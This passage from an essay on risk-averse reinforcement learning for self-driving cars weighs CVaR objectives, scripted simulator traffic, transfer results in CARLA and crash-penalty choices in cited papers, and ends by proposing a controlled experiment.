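$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = g - \frac{p}{\alpha}D,$$

while the mean is $g - pD$. Maximising CVaR at 25% is then the same as maximising the mean with $D$ four times as large. In the running example, this amounts to scoring a crash at −390 instead of −90. If $p$ is above $\alpha$, however, CVaR is simply the return of a crash, and a small reduction in the crash rate makes no difference to it.

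SAC's violation rate in dense traffic was 35%, so every trip in its worst quarter involved a violation. A real car might crash once in a million trips, so its worst quarter would be almost entirely ordinary trips, and CVaR at 25% would mostly measure delays. Success in the simulator is therefore weak evidence that the same CVaR level would suit a real car.

The other drivers also follow scripts. In the left-turn task of *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, 80% of them ignore the agent and 20% accelerate, whereas many human drivers would brake for a car turning across their path. In Greenberg and colleagues' task, the car in front acts independently of the agent, and no third car can move into the gap a cautious agent leaves. On a busy motorway, other drivers might fill that gap repeatedly, so keeping it could delay the agent more than it does in the simulation.

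Testing a trained agent in another simulator gives some idea of how much its results depend on the scripted behavior of other cars. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* tests its agent in CARLA, where the other cars obey traffic laws. At a CVaR level of 100%, the agent crashed on 42% of left turns, compared with 15% in its original training traffic. At a level of 20%, it had no crashes on the left turn and completed 83% of merges. In the earlier merge tests with changed traffic, it had completed at most 57%, even at a less cautious level of 30%. The roads also differed, so we can't attribute the whole change to the other cars' behavior.

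Finally, the results depend on the crash penalty, which researchers choose partly to make learning work. In the same paper's left-turn task, a 5-second turn scores 28.4 points, a 6-second turn scores 25.1, and a crash scores −50. An agent that maximises expected return should therefore accept up to a 4% risk of a crash to save one second, a risk few passengers would take. A risk-averse agent looks better under such a reward partly because the reward penalises crashes too lightly.

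Raising the penalty to −1,000 would still leave the acceptable risk at about 0.3%, but agents trained with that penalty became so cautious that they often didn't attempt the manoeuvre. The paper gives no crash rates for these agents, so we can't compare the higher penalty with a low CVaR level.

A researcher could run the missing experiment by adjusting the penalty until a fast policy and a cautious one earned the same average return, then training one agent on expected return and another on a variance or CVaR objective under that reward. If both agents reached the same average return, any difference in their crash rates would be evidence about the tie-breaking rule, not about which agent had learned to drive better.
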